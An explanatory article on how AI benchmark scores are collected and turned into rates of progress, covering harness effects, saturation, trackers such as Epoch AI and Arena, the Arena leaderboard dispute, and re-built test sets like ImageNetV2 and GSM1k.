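# How fast AI improves on benchmarks, and how composite capability indices measure it

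## What a benchmark score is and what a rate of progress means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label or faulty programs to repair, and the score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right. Because the tasks stay the same while the systems change, dated scores form a record of progress. People cite these scores more often than any other evidence when they argue about how fast AI improves.

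*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers ran one program on several computers to decide which to purchase. From the mid-1980s, IBM researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA brought a similar arrangement to speech recognition and machine translation, with public training data, a list of competitors, and a referee who scored their entries. Teams that had been getting results twice a year could now check an experiment every hour.

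*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The score comes only from the task and the metric, so the claim that it measures reasoning needs a separate argument.

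### From question to score

GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science made up of 198 questions from a larger set, GPQA. The full set has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, and the experts who wrote them tried to make them hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-expert checkers got wrong.

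Vals AI, a company that tests models, describes the procedure on its *GPQA Diamond* results page. The model receives a question with four lettered options and is told to reason step by step, then give its final letter in a set phrase. A short program searches the reply for that phrase and compares the letter with the answer key. The score is the number of matches divided by the number of questions, 198, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. A correct answer earns nothing if the program does not recognise its wording.

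Exact matching is the most common scoring rule. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it for at least part of their scoring, while 17.1% used a second language model as a judge and 13.0% used human raters. Programming benchmarks usually check whether the model's code passes a suite of software tests.

A benchmark harness is the set of prompts, tools, context management and retry rules through which a model runs on the benchmark. The harness matters little on a plain question-and-answer test. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that one model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across various prompts and sampling settings, a spread that was not statistically significant with only 198 questions. The harness matters more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified,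 a set of 500 software repair problems, changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

The computer that runs a test can also affect the score. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the agent test Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings of computing resources after noticing that a strict memory limit could let a momentary spike shut down a task the agent would otherwise have finished. A score therefore describes how a model performs in a particular harness on a particular machine, and part of the gap between two scores from different set-ups may have nothing to do with progress.

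### Floor, ceiling and frontier

The frontier score is the best score that any system has reached on a benchmark by a given date, so it never falls. When GPQA Diamond came out, its frontier score was around 39%, reached by OpenAI's GPT-4. In the Vals AI table of 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first with 95.45%.

Growth in training compute and the development of reasoning models did much to raise frontier scores over those years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. These operations are counted in FLOP, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers train reasoning models, largely by rewarding correct results, to write out long intermediate steps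 before answering.

A system that picked letters at random would score 25% on four-option questions. This is called the chance floor. GPT-4's 39% was only 14 points above it, so the score is much less impressive than it first appears.

A human baseline is the score of people on the same tasks, and it depends heavily on who those people are. On the full GPQA set, experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognized their own mistakes. Skilled non-experts scored 34% with web access and more than half an hour per question. *All evaluations*, a catalogue of tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives the 65% and the 34% in its description of the 198 Diamond questions. Those figures don't really apply to Diamond, because it contains only questions that both expert checkers got right, and a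 fair expert baseline for it would need new experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls on developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. Without those details, a claim that a model is "better than humans" is hard to interpret.

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score attainable given the errors in the benchmark itself. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores about 96%. Such errors are common. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) catalogues them in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and some carried over to its successor, MMLU-Pro. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work in which high error rates led practitioners to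 choose the weaker model.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems because they all score near its ceiling. An old example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best accuracy on it was 91% in 2021 and improved by 0.1 percentage points in 2022. A recent example is GPQA, which Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls clearly saturated. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA's Diamond set on new models, and first and third place in its final table are 0.75 percentage points apart, which is equivalent to one and a half questions.

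Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that models can continue to differ from one another well above the human baseline. On a visual question-answering test in the Stanford HAI article, the top model scored 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%, which left plenty of room for a better model to score higher.

A benchmark is therefore informative only for a while. Very weak systems all score at the floor and very strong ones all score at the ceiling, so the benchmark can't distinguish among them. Epoch AI observes that models now pass quickly through the range in between. It addresses this with a composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks of different difficulty into one number. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model to estimate roughly how much information is lost near the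 ceiling. In it, a score of 50% on a very hard mathematics test determines a system's position on the index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4.

### One series, several speeds

On a hypothetical benchmark with free-form answers, where guessing scores close to 0%, the frontier scores at the end of four successive years are 20%, 50%, 80% and 92%.

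| End of year | Frontier score | Points gained in the year | Errors left | Share of errors removed in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | 80% | – |
| 2 | 50% | 30 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 30 | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 12 | 8% | 60% |

In points per year, progress was steady and then dropped by more than half. The last column divides the fall in errors by the errors that were there at the start of the year, so for year 4 it is (20 − 8) / 20, or 60%. By that reckoning progress sped up in year 3 and then held its pace. (Log-odds, a scale that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, would show a milder slowdown than points do.)

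All of these calculations are correct. The gain in points measures how many more tasks of this kind a system can now do. Someone who has to correct the system's failures will care that the share of tasks that need redoing has fallen from one in five to one in twelve or thirteen.

People also express speed as years until saturation. Suppose saturation means a score of 95%, and a forecaster at the end of year 2 has only the scores so far. Extending the gain of 30 points a year gives saturation in 1.5 years. Extending the 37.5% yearly cut in errors gives 4.9 years, because errors must shrink from 50% to 5% and each year multiplies them by 0.625. If errors keep falling by 60% a year after year 4, saturation actually takes about 2.5 years. Both forecasts were reasonable extrapolations from the same two scores, but the first was about a year too short and the second more than two years too long.

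Measured this way, a benchmark yields a single lifetime, so any claim that progress is speeding up requires a second benchmark for comparison. Suppose an older test took six years to go from 20% to 95%, and this one took three and a half. Someone could then report that progress had become much faster, in the same year that the number of points gained per year collapsed. But the lifetime also depends on how hard the test is. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, excluded every question that leading models of the time could answer (University of Sydney, 2026), so the first scores were tiny, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. Selecting questions this way produces low starting scores whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly.

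A benchmark's ceiling also affects the measured rate of progress. If 4% of the questions in the invented series have wrong answer keys, models can only remove the errors below 96%, and the shares of those errors removed each year become 39%, 65% and 75%. Progress in the final year, which looked steady before, now looks like an acceleration, even though the scores are the same. I would not trust a claim that progress is speeding up near the top of a benchmark unless it came with an estimate of the ceiling.

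### Three claims that run together

Suppose the invented benchmark is a mathematics test. A rise from 20% to 92% might lead someone to say that scores on this test rose, that systems got better at this kind of mathematics problem, or that systems became more capable in general. People often make these claims together, but they need quite different evidence.

That scores rose needs only the record, provided the questions, the scoring rule and the harness stayed comparable.

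The claim that systems got better at this kind of problem extends to questions that are not in the benchmark. It fails if the models had already seen the answers. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, inflates scores, and Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not currently track or disclose it. Even without contamination, the claim can fail if the questions are unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

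General capability is even harder to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that no capability of a language model can be measured directly, as height can. Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general capability, because any dataset is finite and specific, and the tasks in supposedly general datasets such as ImageNet were mostly the ones their makers had available. This objection seems right to me when a claim of general capability rests on one test. It is weaker when the claim rests on a pattern across dozens of tests, where the evidence is mixed.

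Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from a knowledge test and a reasoning test were often about as similar as rankings from two reasoning tests. This gives some support to the idea of general capability, since a broad common ability would be expected to produce that pattern. It also means that a gain on a "reasoning" test may not reflect better reasoning in particular. Test format may explain some of the agreement, because in some cases tests with the same format agreed more closely than tests of the same ability. The study compared models with one another, which does not show that their abilities rise together over time.

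Turning benchmark scores into a rate of progress that can support any of these claims takes several steps. The first are to collect results, account for missing ones, and use new test sets to check whether the gains are genuine. The next are to choose a scale, fit a curve to one benchmark, separate sudden jumps from smooth trends in long records, and measure how long benchmarks last, with the hard benchmarks of 2023 to 2026 as the most recent cases. Many benchmarks can then be combined into one index, whose growth can be measured and tested for acceleration. The remaining steps are to compare domains, relate scores to training compute, and make and grade forecasts. All of these steps are needed before judging what the trends show about general capability.

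## Collecting benchmark results and allowing for what is missing

Benchmark scores are usually scattered across developers' launch posts, academic papers and independent testers' websites, so anyone measuring the rate of progress must collect them or rely on someone else's collection. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), written by the maintainers of a shared library of AI tests, lists the lack of a central source among their main difficulties, along with documentation too thin for others to reproduce a result.

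### The trackers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, started an early general collection of benchmark results, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017). It took scores from blog posts, review articles and websites on single subfields, and used research papers to fill the gaps. EFF wanted to know for which types of AI it should start to address legal, political and safety questions. It has not updated the page since 2017.

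Papers with Code grew much larger. It was a wiki that filed each result under a task, a dataset and a metric, and showed who held the top score for each combination and what code they used. Robert Stojnic, one of its creators, counted 1,500 leaderboards and over 1,000 tasks, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. Meta, its owner, shut it in July 2025. According to *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), published by CodeSOTA, a site meant to replace the wiki, the old address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The data survives as a frozen archive, which preserves the history of thousands of small tests. Every series in it stops by July 2025, so someone who plotted them without knowing this could mistake the end of the data for a halt in AI progress.

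EFF and Papers with Code copied results and ran no tests of their own. Stanford's annual AI Index also relies mainly on other people's results. The first edition, AI Index (2017), included technical-performance measures, and AI Index (2019) cites Papers with Code among its sources for ImageNet. A score could therefore pass from a paper to Papers with Code and then to the AI Index before most readers saw it.

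Other trackers run the models themselves. Stanford's HELM puts models through common tests and reports accuracy along with measures such as fairness and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right (Jo and Wilson, 2026, *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*). Hugging Face ran a common set of tests on downloadable models for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which it retired in 2025. Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, also run their own tests.

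Epoch AI (2024) combines the two approaches in its Benchmarking Hub, which opened that November. It runs some tests itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. It copies other results from official leaderboards or primary sources and records the source of each. *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI's list for its composite index, covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models and separates Epoch's own runs from external results.

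Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena, has no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better reply. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each AI system a score R such that the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. The method lets Arena rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them.

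Epoch, Artificial Analysis, ARC Prize and Arena were still adding results in autumn 2026. The latest entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is dated 26 October.

### Choices behind a single line on a chart

Jo and Wilson treat a model's result on a question as its true ability on that question, plus shifts caused by the question's phrasing, the surrounding context, and settings such as sampling temperature, plus a random error. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the random error. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which gives a steady average for Epoch's settings but doesn't show what other settings would have produced.

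This matters whenever a series mixes scores from different testers. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to settings but can't identify which ones, because developers often don't report their prompt and temperature. A chart that used Epoch's score for one model and a developer's score for the next could show a ten-point gain even if the models were equally capable. In a later article, however, Epoch found that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond matched independent runs.

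Strict answer formats distort the early scores in a series. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b, well below what random guessing would score, because these older models often failed to put their answer in the required form. Scores rose as models learned to follow the format, and on a chart that rise looks like progress in science.

The way testers access a model can lower the scores of the newest models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on the agent test tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. When Epoch ran open models through various hosting companies, some hosts cut replies short or returned errors, and hosts were noticeably worse at serving a recent model than an established one. Hosts tend to fix such bugs over time, but until they do, recent progress looks slower than it is.

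Anyone collecting results must also decide whether to record a model's best result or its result in an ordinary set-up. Epoch advises using one standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the frontier can do. Fitting the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, raises the same problem. Many of Arena's entries now include the effort level in their names, and a few also include the harness.

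Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Epoch lists the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate tests. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from a new kind of session with longer and harder prompts. It had to correct for two biases in these votes, one of which favoured whichever model appeared on the left. That October it changed how one of its agent scores works, which changed many models' results.

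Finally, each score needs a date. Suppose a model released in March 2023 scores 40% and one released in March 2025 scores 80%. By release date, scores rise 20 points a year. If a tracker first tested the older model in March 2024 and the newer one at release, plotting by test date doubles the rate to 40 points a year. The delay is shorter for new models but varies by leaderboard. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Arena added it to its coding leaderboard on 5 September, its text leaderboard on 11 September and its search leaderboard on 13 October. Release dates show when a capability became available, though the developer had it earlier.

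### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The benchmark measures whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes. On the day Astra came out, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results by reasoning effort.

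| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline score of 62.7% comes from a Standard run at maximum effort and the 99.9% from a Provider Adapter run at high effort, so the two differ in effort as well as harness. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points, and at low effort it is 80.5. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none in the Adapter, where every run scored close to 100%. Even with no reasoning effort, the Adapter beat the best Standard run by 34 points. The most expensive Adapter run cost $23,457, less than the cheapest Standard run at $26,098.

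Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology site TNW did so in its launch coverage, and explained the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, and Sol's came from the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gain of 92.1 points, but on the Standard harness Astra gained 54.9 points over Sol, which is still very large. About 40% of the apparent gain came from the change of test conditions. Measuring the gain on the Provider Adapter would require a score for Sol there too.

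Both of Astra's scores are useful. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for like-for-like comparison across developers, and it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games on that harness. Someone choosing a product may care more about the Adapter score, since customers can use the features behind it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. An analyst can draw a line for each harness, but a line that switches from one to the other partway has a false jump.

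### Which tests get built

People write new benchmarks because models have mastered the old ones, so they look for tasks that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest example, because it filtered out questions that leading models answered correctly. Such a filter can also make scores rise when models haven't improved. If a model gets each of 1,000 questions right half the time, and a new test keeps only the 500 or so that it fails on one attempt, its recorded score on that test is zero, but it would score about 50% on a second attempt. Real models are more consistent, so the effect is smaller, but it always inflates the first measured gains.

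Trackers add to this when they replace tests that have become too easy. Epoch started with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, partly because models had not yet saturated them, and it added a harder mathematics test as scores on MATH Level 5 neared the maximum. Replacing tests helps tell good models apart, but an average of yearly gains on the current tests then covers only the steep middle of each test's curve, where scores rise fastest, so it is higher than the average gain on any one set of tests followed from start to finish.

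Benchmarks also tend to cover tasks that a program can mark. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier comparison of what clinicians wanted from AI with the available clinical datasets. It found no benchmarks for the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation and administrative work. The bias towards tasks that a program can mark probably makes overall AI progress look faster than it is, because training reasoning models also works best on tasks where a program can check the result.

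### Which scores get reported

Developers choose which benchmark results to include in their launch posts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, all tests that the model had saturated. Developers have less reason to include a test on which a new model barely improved. If the choice of tests changes from one release to the next, a series built from launch posts will overstate the rate of improvement.

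Developers can tailor a model to do well on Arena, even though the public does the scoring. In April 2025, it emerged that Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard to please human voters. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) then audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models the site ranks. They gathered records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also sampled the live site from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names. They traced 27 of these to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many variants privately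 and release only the one that did best.

The objection to this is statistical. Votes are finite, so each variant's estimated score β̂ is partly luck, and

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

whenever there are at least two variants and the estimates vary at all. The highest of several scores is on average above what a typical variant would get. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

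The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues report two results for the same simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that these sizes result from a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own analysis found an advantage of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrank towards zero as new votes came in. Arena also noted, correctly, that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped.

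The numbers can be reconciled by considering how much the variants' scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Arena's 11 points therefore imply a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is roughly what luck alone would give after 3,000 votes. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants needs a standard deviation of about 65. Identical copies would differ by far less, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters like them.

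A technical note in Arena's defence, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this distinction and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena has the better case on luck, since fresh votes remove its effect. But fresh votes don't correct for a variant that really pleases Arena's voters and is no better at anything else, and the customised Llama 4 suggests that developers look for such variants. Willison complained that Arena's first replies didn't address selective publication at all.

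The audit also charged that the big developers received far more of Arena's data, with about 20% each going to OpenAI and Google, and that such data helps. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from nothing to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI rather than human voters, so the experiment shows that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts, but not how much it helps on Arena itself. The audit further charged that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models while listing only 47 as retired, which weakens the chain of comparisons that the scores depend on.

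Arena also disputed the charge of favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Under the April 2026 rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Developers may still test several variants and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and for publication of every score, but the rules include neither.

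These advantages inflate the measured rate of progress only if they grow over time. A constant 20-point lift for every release raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. But if developers went from testing one variant to testing 27 over two years, and gained 20 points by doing so, the slope is 10 points a year too steep. Frontier scores can be inflated in a similar way even when everyone is honest, because the frontier is the highest of many noisy results. With random error of 2 points per score, the top score among ten equally good models will be about 3 points above their true level, and this excess grows as more models are added.

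### Which tests get tracked

Ott and colleagues used Papers with Code to map 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from at least three different dates, roughly the minimum needed to see a trend. To sort progress curves by shape, they required at least five record scores over at least a year, and 654 benchmarks qualified. Steady growth was the most common shape, followed by an early rise that levelled off, then a long flat stretch that ended in a burst. Any general statement about how benchmark scores move therefore rests on about a sixth of the benchmarks.

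Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most used 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. The popular datasets were more likely than the least used to have their own leaderboard (35% versus none) and a first or last author from a leading company or university (50% versus 20%). Popularity is partly related to quality, but also to who made the test and how easy it is to publicize a result on it.

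Ott and colleagues also estimated how much Papers with Code had missed. They read a random sample of 365 of the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited any of 20 chosen datasets, and found that 14 reported a score that was a record at the time. That rate implies about 291 such papers among the full 7,595, of which Papers with Code included 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is wide, from about 20% to 60%. Missing records make the frontier look lower than it was and make advances appear later. They also make individual jumps look larger, because two modest advances appear as one when the first is missing.

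Leaving out abandoned tests, by contrast, can make progress look faster than it was, because researchers sometimes abandon a benchmark when nobody can make headway on it. If scores on three tests rise by 30, 10 and 2 points a year, the average is 14, but dropping the slowest test raises it to 20. But flat scores in an old database may only mean that no one has tried the test lately, and a current model might solve all of it immediately.

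### Correcting for the gaps

Analysts usually deal with a shifting sample by using a fixed panel. They choose the tests and the rule for selecting models beforehand, then score every model on every test. In the example above, the slow test would stay in and the average would remain 14. A fixed panel becomes less informative as its tests saturate, so analysts should introduce new tests before dropping the old ones. If the same models take both sets for a while, analysts can measure how much the change of tests shifts the scores and remove that shift from the trend. How much weight to give each test is a separate problem, which composite indices have to address.

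Independent reruns deal with selective reporting, as long as they cover old models as well as new ones. If they cover only new models, the trend mixes scores obtained under the developers' settings with scores obtained under the tester's. Some models can't be rerun. Outsiders could never run PaLM or Gopher, two early Google systems, so Epoch has no results of its own for them, and outsiders can't test a model again once its developer withdraws it. Saved transcripts from earlier runs can still be rescored if the scoring rule turns out to be faulty. Epoch publishes transcripts for most of its own runs, behind a check that keeps out bots that might feed them into training data.

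Abandoned tests should stay in the sample with their last score marked as a minimum, since the best score can't have fallen and may have risen without being recorded. It would be better still to run current models on 50 benchmarks drawn at random from the 1,830 that Ott and colleagues found with fewer than three dated results. If scores there have risen as much as on the popular benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks has introduced little bias. A much smaller rise would show how much the popular benchmarks overstate progress.

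Where uncertainty remains, analysts can at least record their choices. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers state their assumptions. In a time series, each point needs its benchmark version, harness, reasoning effort, number of runs, tester, release date and test date. Anyone can then easily recompute the rate of improvement under different rules and see whether a claimed acceleration still appears.

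## Checking whether gains are genuine with new test sets

Good records make scores comparable, but a model can still score higher only because it is better prepared for one particular test. To check for this, researchers produce new questions using the original test's method, run older and newer models on both versions, and compare how far each model's score falls and whether the ranking changes.

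A model can score lower on the new version of a test because it had memorised questions from the old one. Its developer may also have tuned it to the old test, by training it on questions in the same format or by keeping whichever variant of the model scored best. Or the new questions may be unintentionally harder. A drop caused by harder questions is not evidence against the model, so the experiment is only useful if researchers can separate that effect from memorisation and tuning.

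### Splitting a gain in two

Suppose a model from two years ago and a current model take both versions of a test.

| | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Later model | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Gain | 30 points | 22 points | |

The earlier model's 2-point drop suggests the new questions are slightly harder. If they are also 2 points harder for the later model, the other 8 points of its drop come from advantages specific to the old test. The genuine gain is then 22 points, or 73% of the original 30, and the rate of progress falls from 15 points a year to 11.

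This split assumes that the new test's extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful near the top of the scale. Measured in log-odds, the gain on the new test is only 59% of the gain on the old one. The split also assumes that the earlier model had no special advantage on the old test. If it had one, the 8 points measure only how much that advantage grew. The split also requires that neither model has seen the new questions and that the harness stays the same. It counts gains from tuning to a format that both tests share as genuine, because such tuning raises scores on both.

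The tests also have to be large enough. With 1,000 questions in each, the 95% margin of error on the 8-point difference is roughly 5 points either way. With 200 questions in each, it is about 12 points, so the whole difference could be due to chance.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small labelled photographs. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years and commonly tuned their models on the test images, so there was good reason to suspect that scores were inflated.

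For ImageNet, the team took pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. At least ten online workers checked whether each picture showed the right object, following instructions based on the original ones. The new set had 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two authors labelled them.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a more lenient measure, which only requires the correct label to be among the model's top five guesses, it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress on the original test.

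The ranking hardly changed, however. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and AlexNet, a famous early neural network, ranked 64th on both. A straight line fitted the scores well:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test therefore came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Between AlexNet and the best model, scores rose 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new, so by the split above, the entire gain was genuine. If years of tuning had inflated later models' scores more than earlier ones', the slope would have been below 1.

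Chance can't explain the drop either, because it accounts for about one point with 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues therefore mainly suspected that the new images were harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, varying how many workers had to agree that a picture showed the object.

| How the team chose images | Average share of workers selecting each image | Average change from the original score |
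|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's agreement rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing one detail of how images were selected moved the average score by 14 points, about the range spanned by nearly all the networks developed after AlexNet. But selection rates don't fully explain the difference in scores between the original set and the matched version. Workers selected images in the original set at an average rate of 71%, slightly below the rate for the matched version, yet models still scored much higher on the original.

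The team also offered a simple model of how a harder test could lower every score without changing the ranking. Give each AI model a skill s, and let the images' difficulty follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The expected score is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. If only the mean difficulty rises, every model moves down by the same amount inside the brackets. The actual drops come close to this. The best model's fall from 82.9% to 72.2% is a shift of 0.36 on that scale, and AlexNet's fall from 56.5% to 44.0% is a shift of 0.31. The gain between them on the new test is 94% of the gain on the old one by this measure, compared with 107% in points.

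The experiment can't rule out that tuning inflated all the scores by a similar amount. Such inflation would make the level of performance look too high but wouldn't affect the rate of progress.

### GSM1k and memorised arithmetic problems

Language models learn from text scraped from the internet, where test questions circulate, so they have more opportunity to memorise a test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies human-labelled data, rebuilt the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems. They called the new set GSM1k.

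The team showed each human writer three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. The writers did not use language models. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed some of these so that the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

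GSM1k's creators also checked whether its problems were as hard as GSM8K's. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K and were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same time, so the new set may be slightly easier. A third check used two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, and each did about equally well on both sets. This check is weak because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

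The first version of the study reported drops of up to 13 points and singled out Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral, which fell by almost 10. In a later version, the largest drop was 8 points, and none of the four Phi-3 models fell by more than 4.4. Between these versions, the test set shrank from 1,250 problems to 1,205, and the team raised the limit on a model's answer from 256 to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A short limit can cut off a model before it reaches its answer, which may account for some of the change.

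These are some of the later results:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
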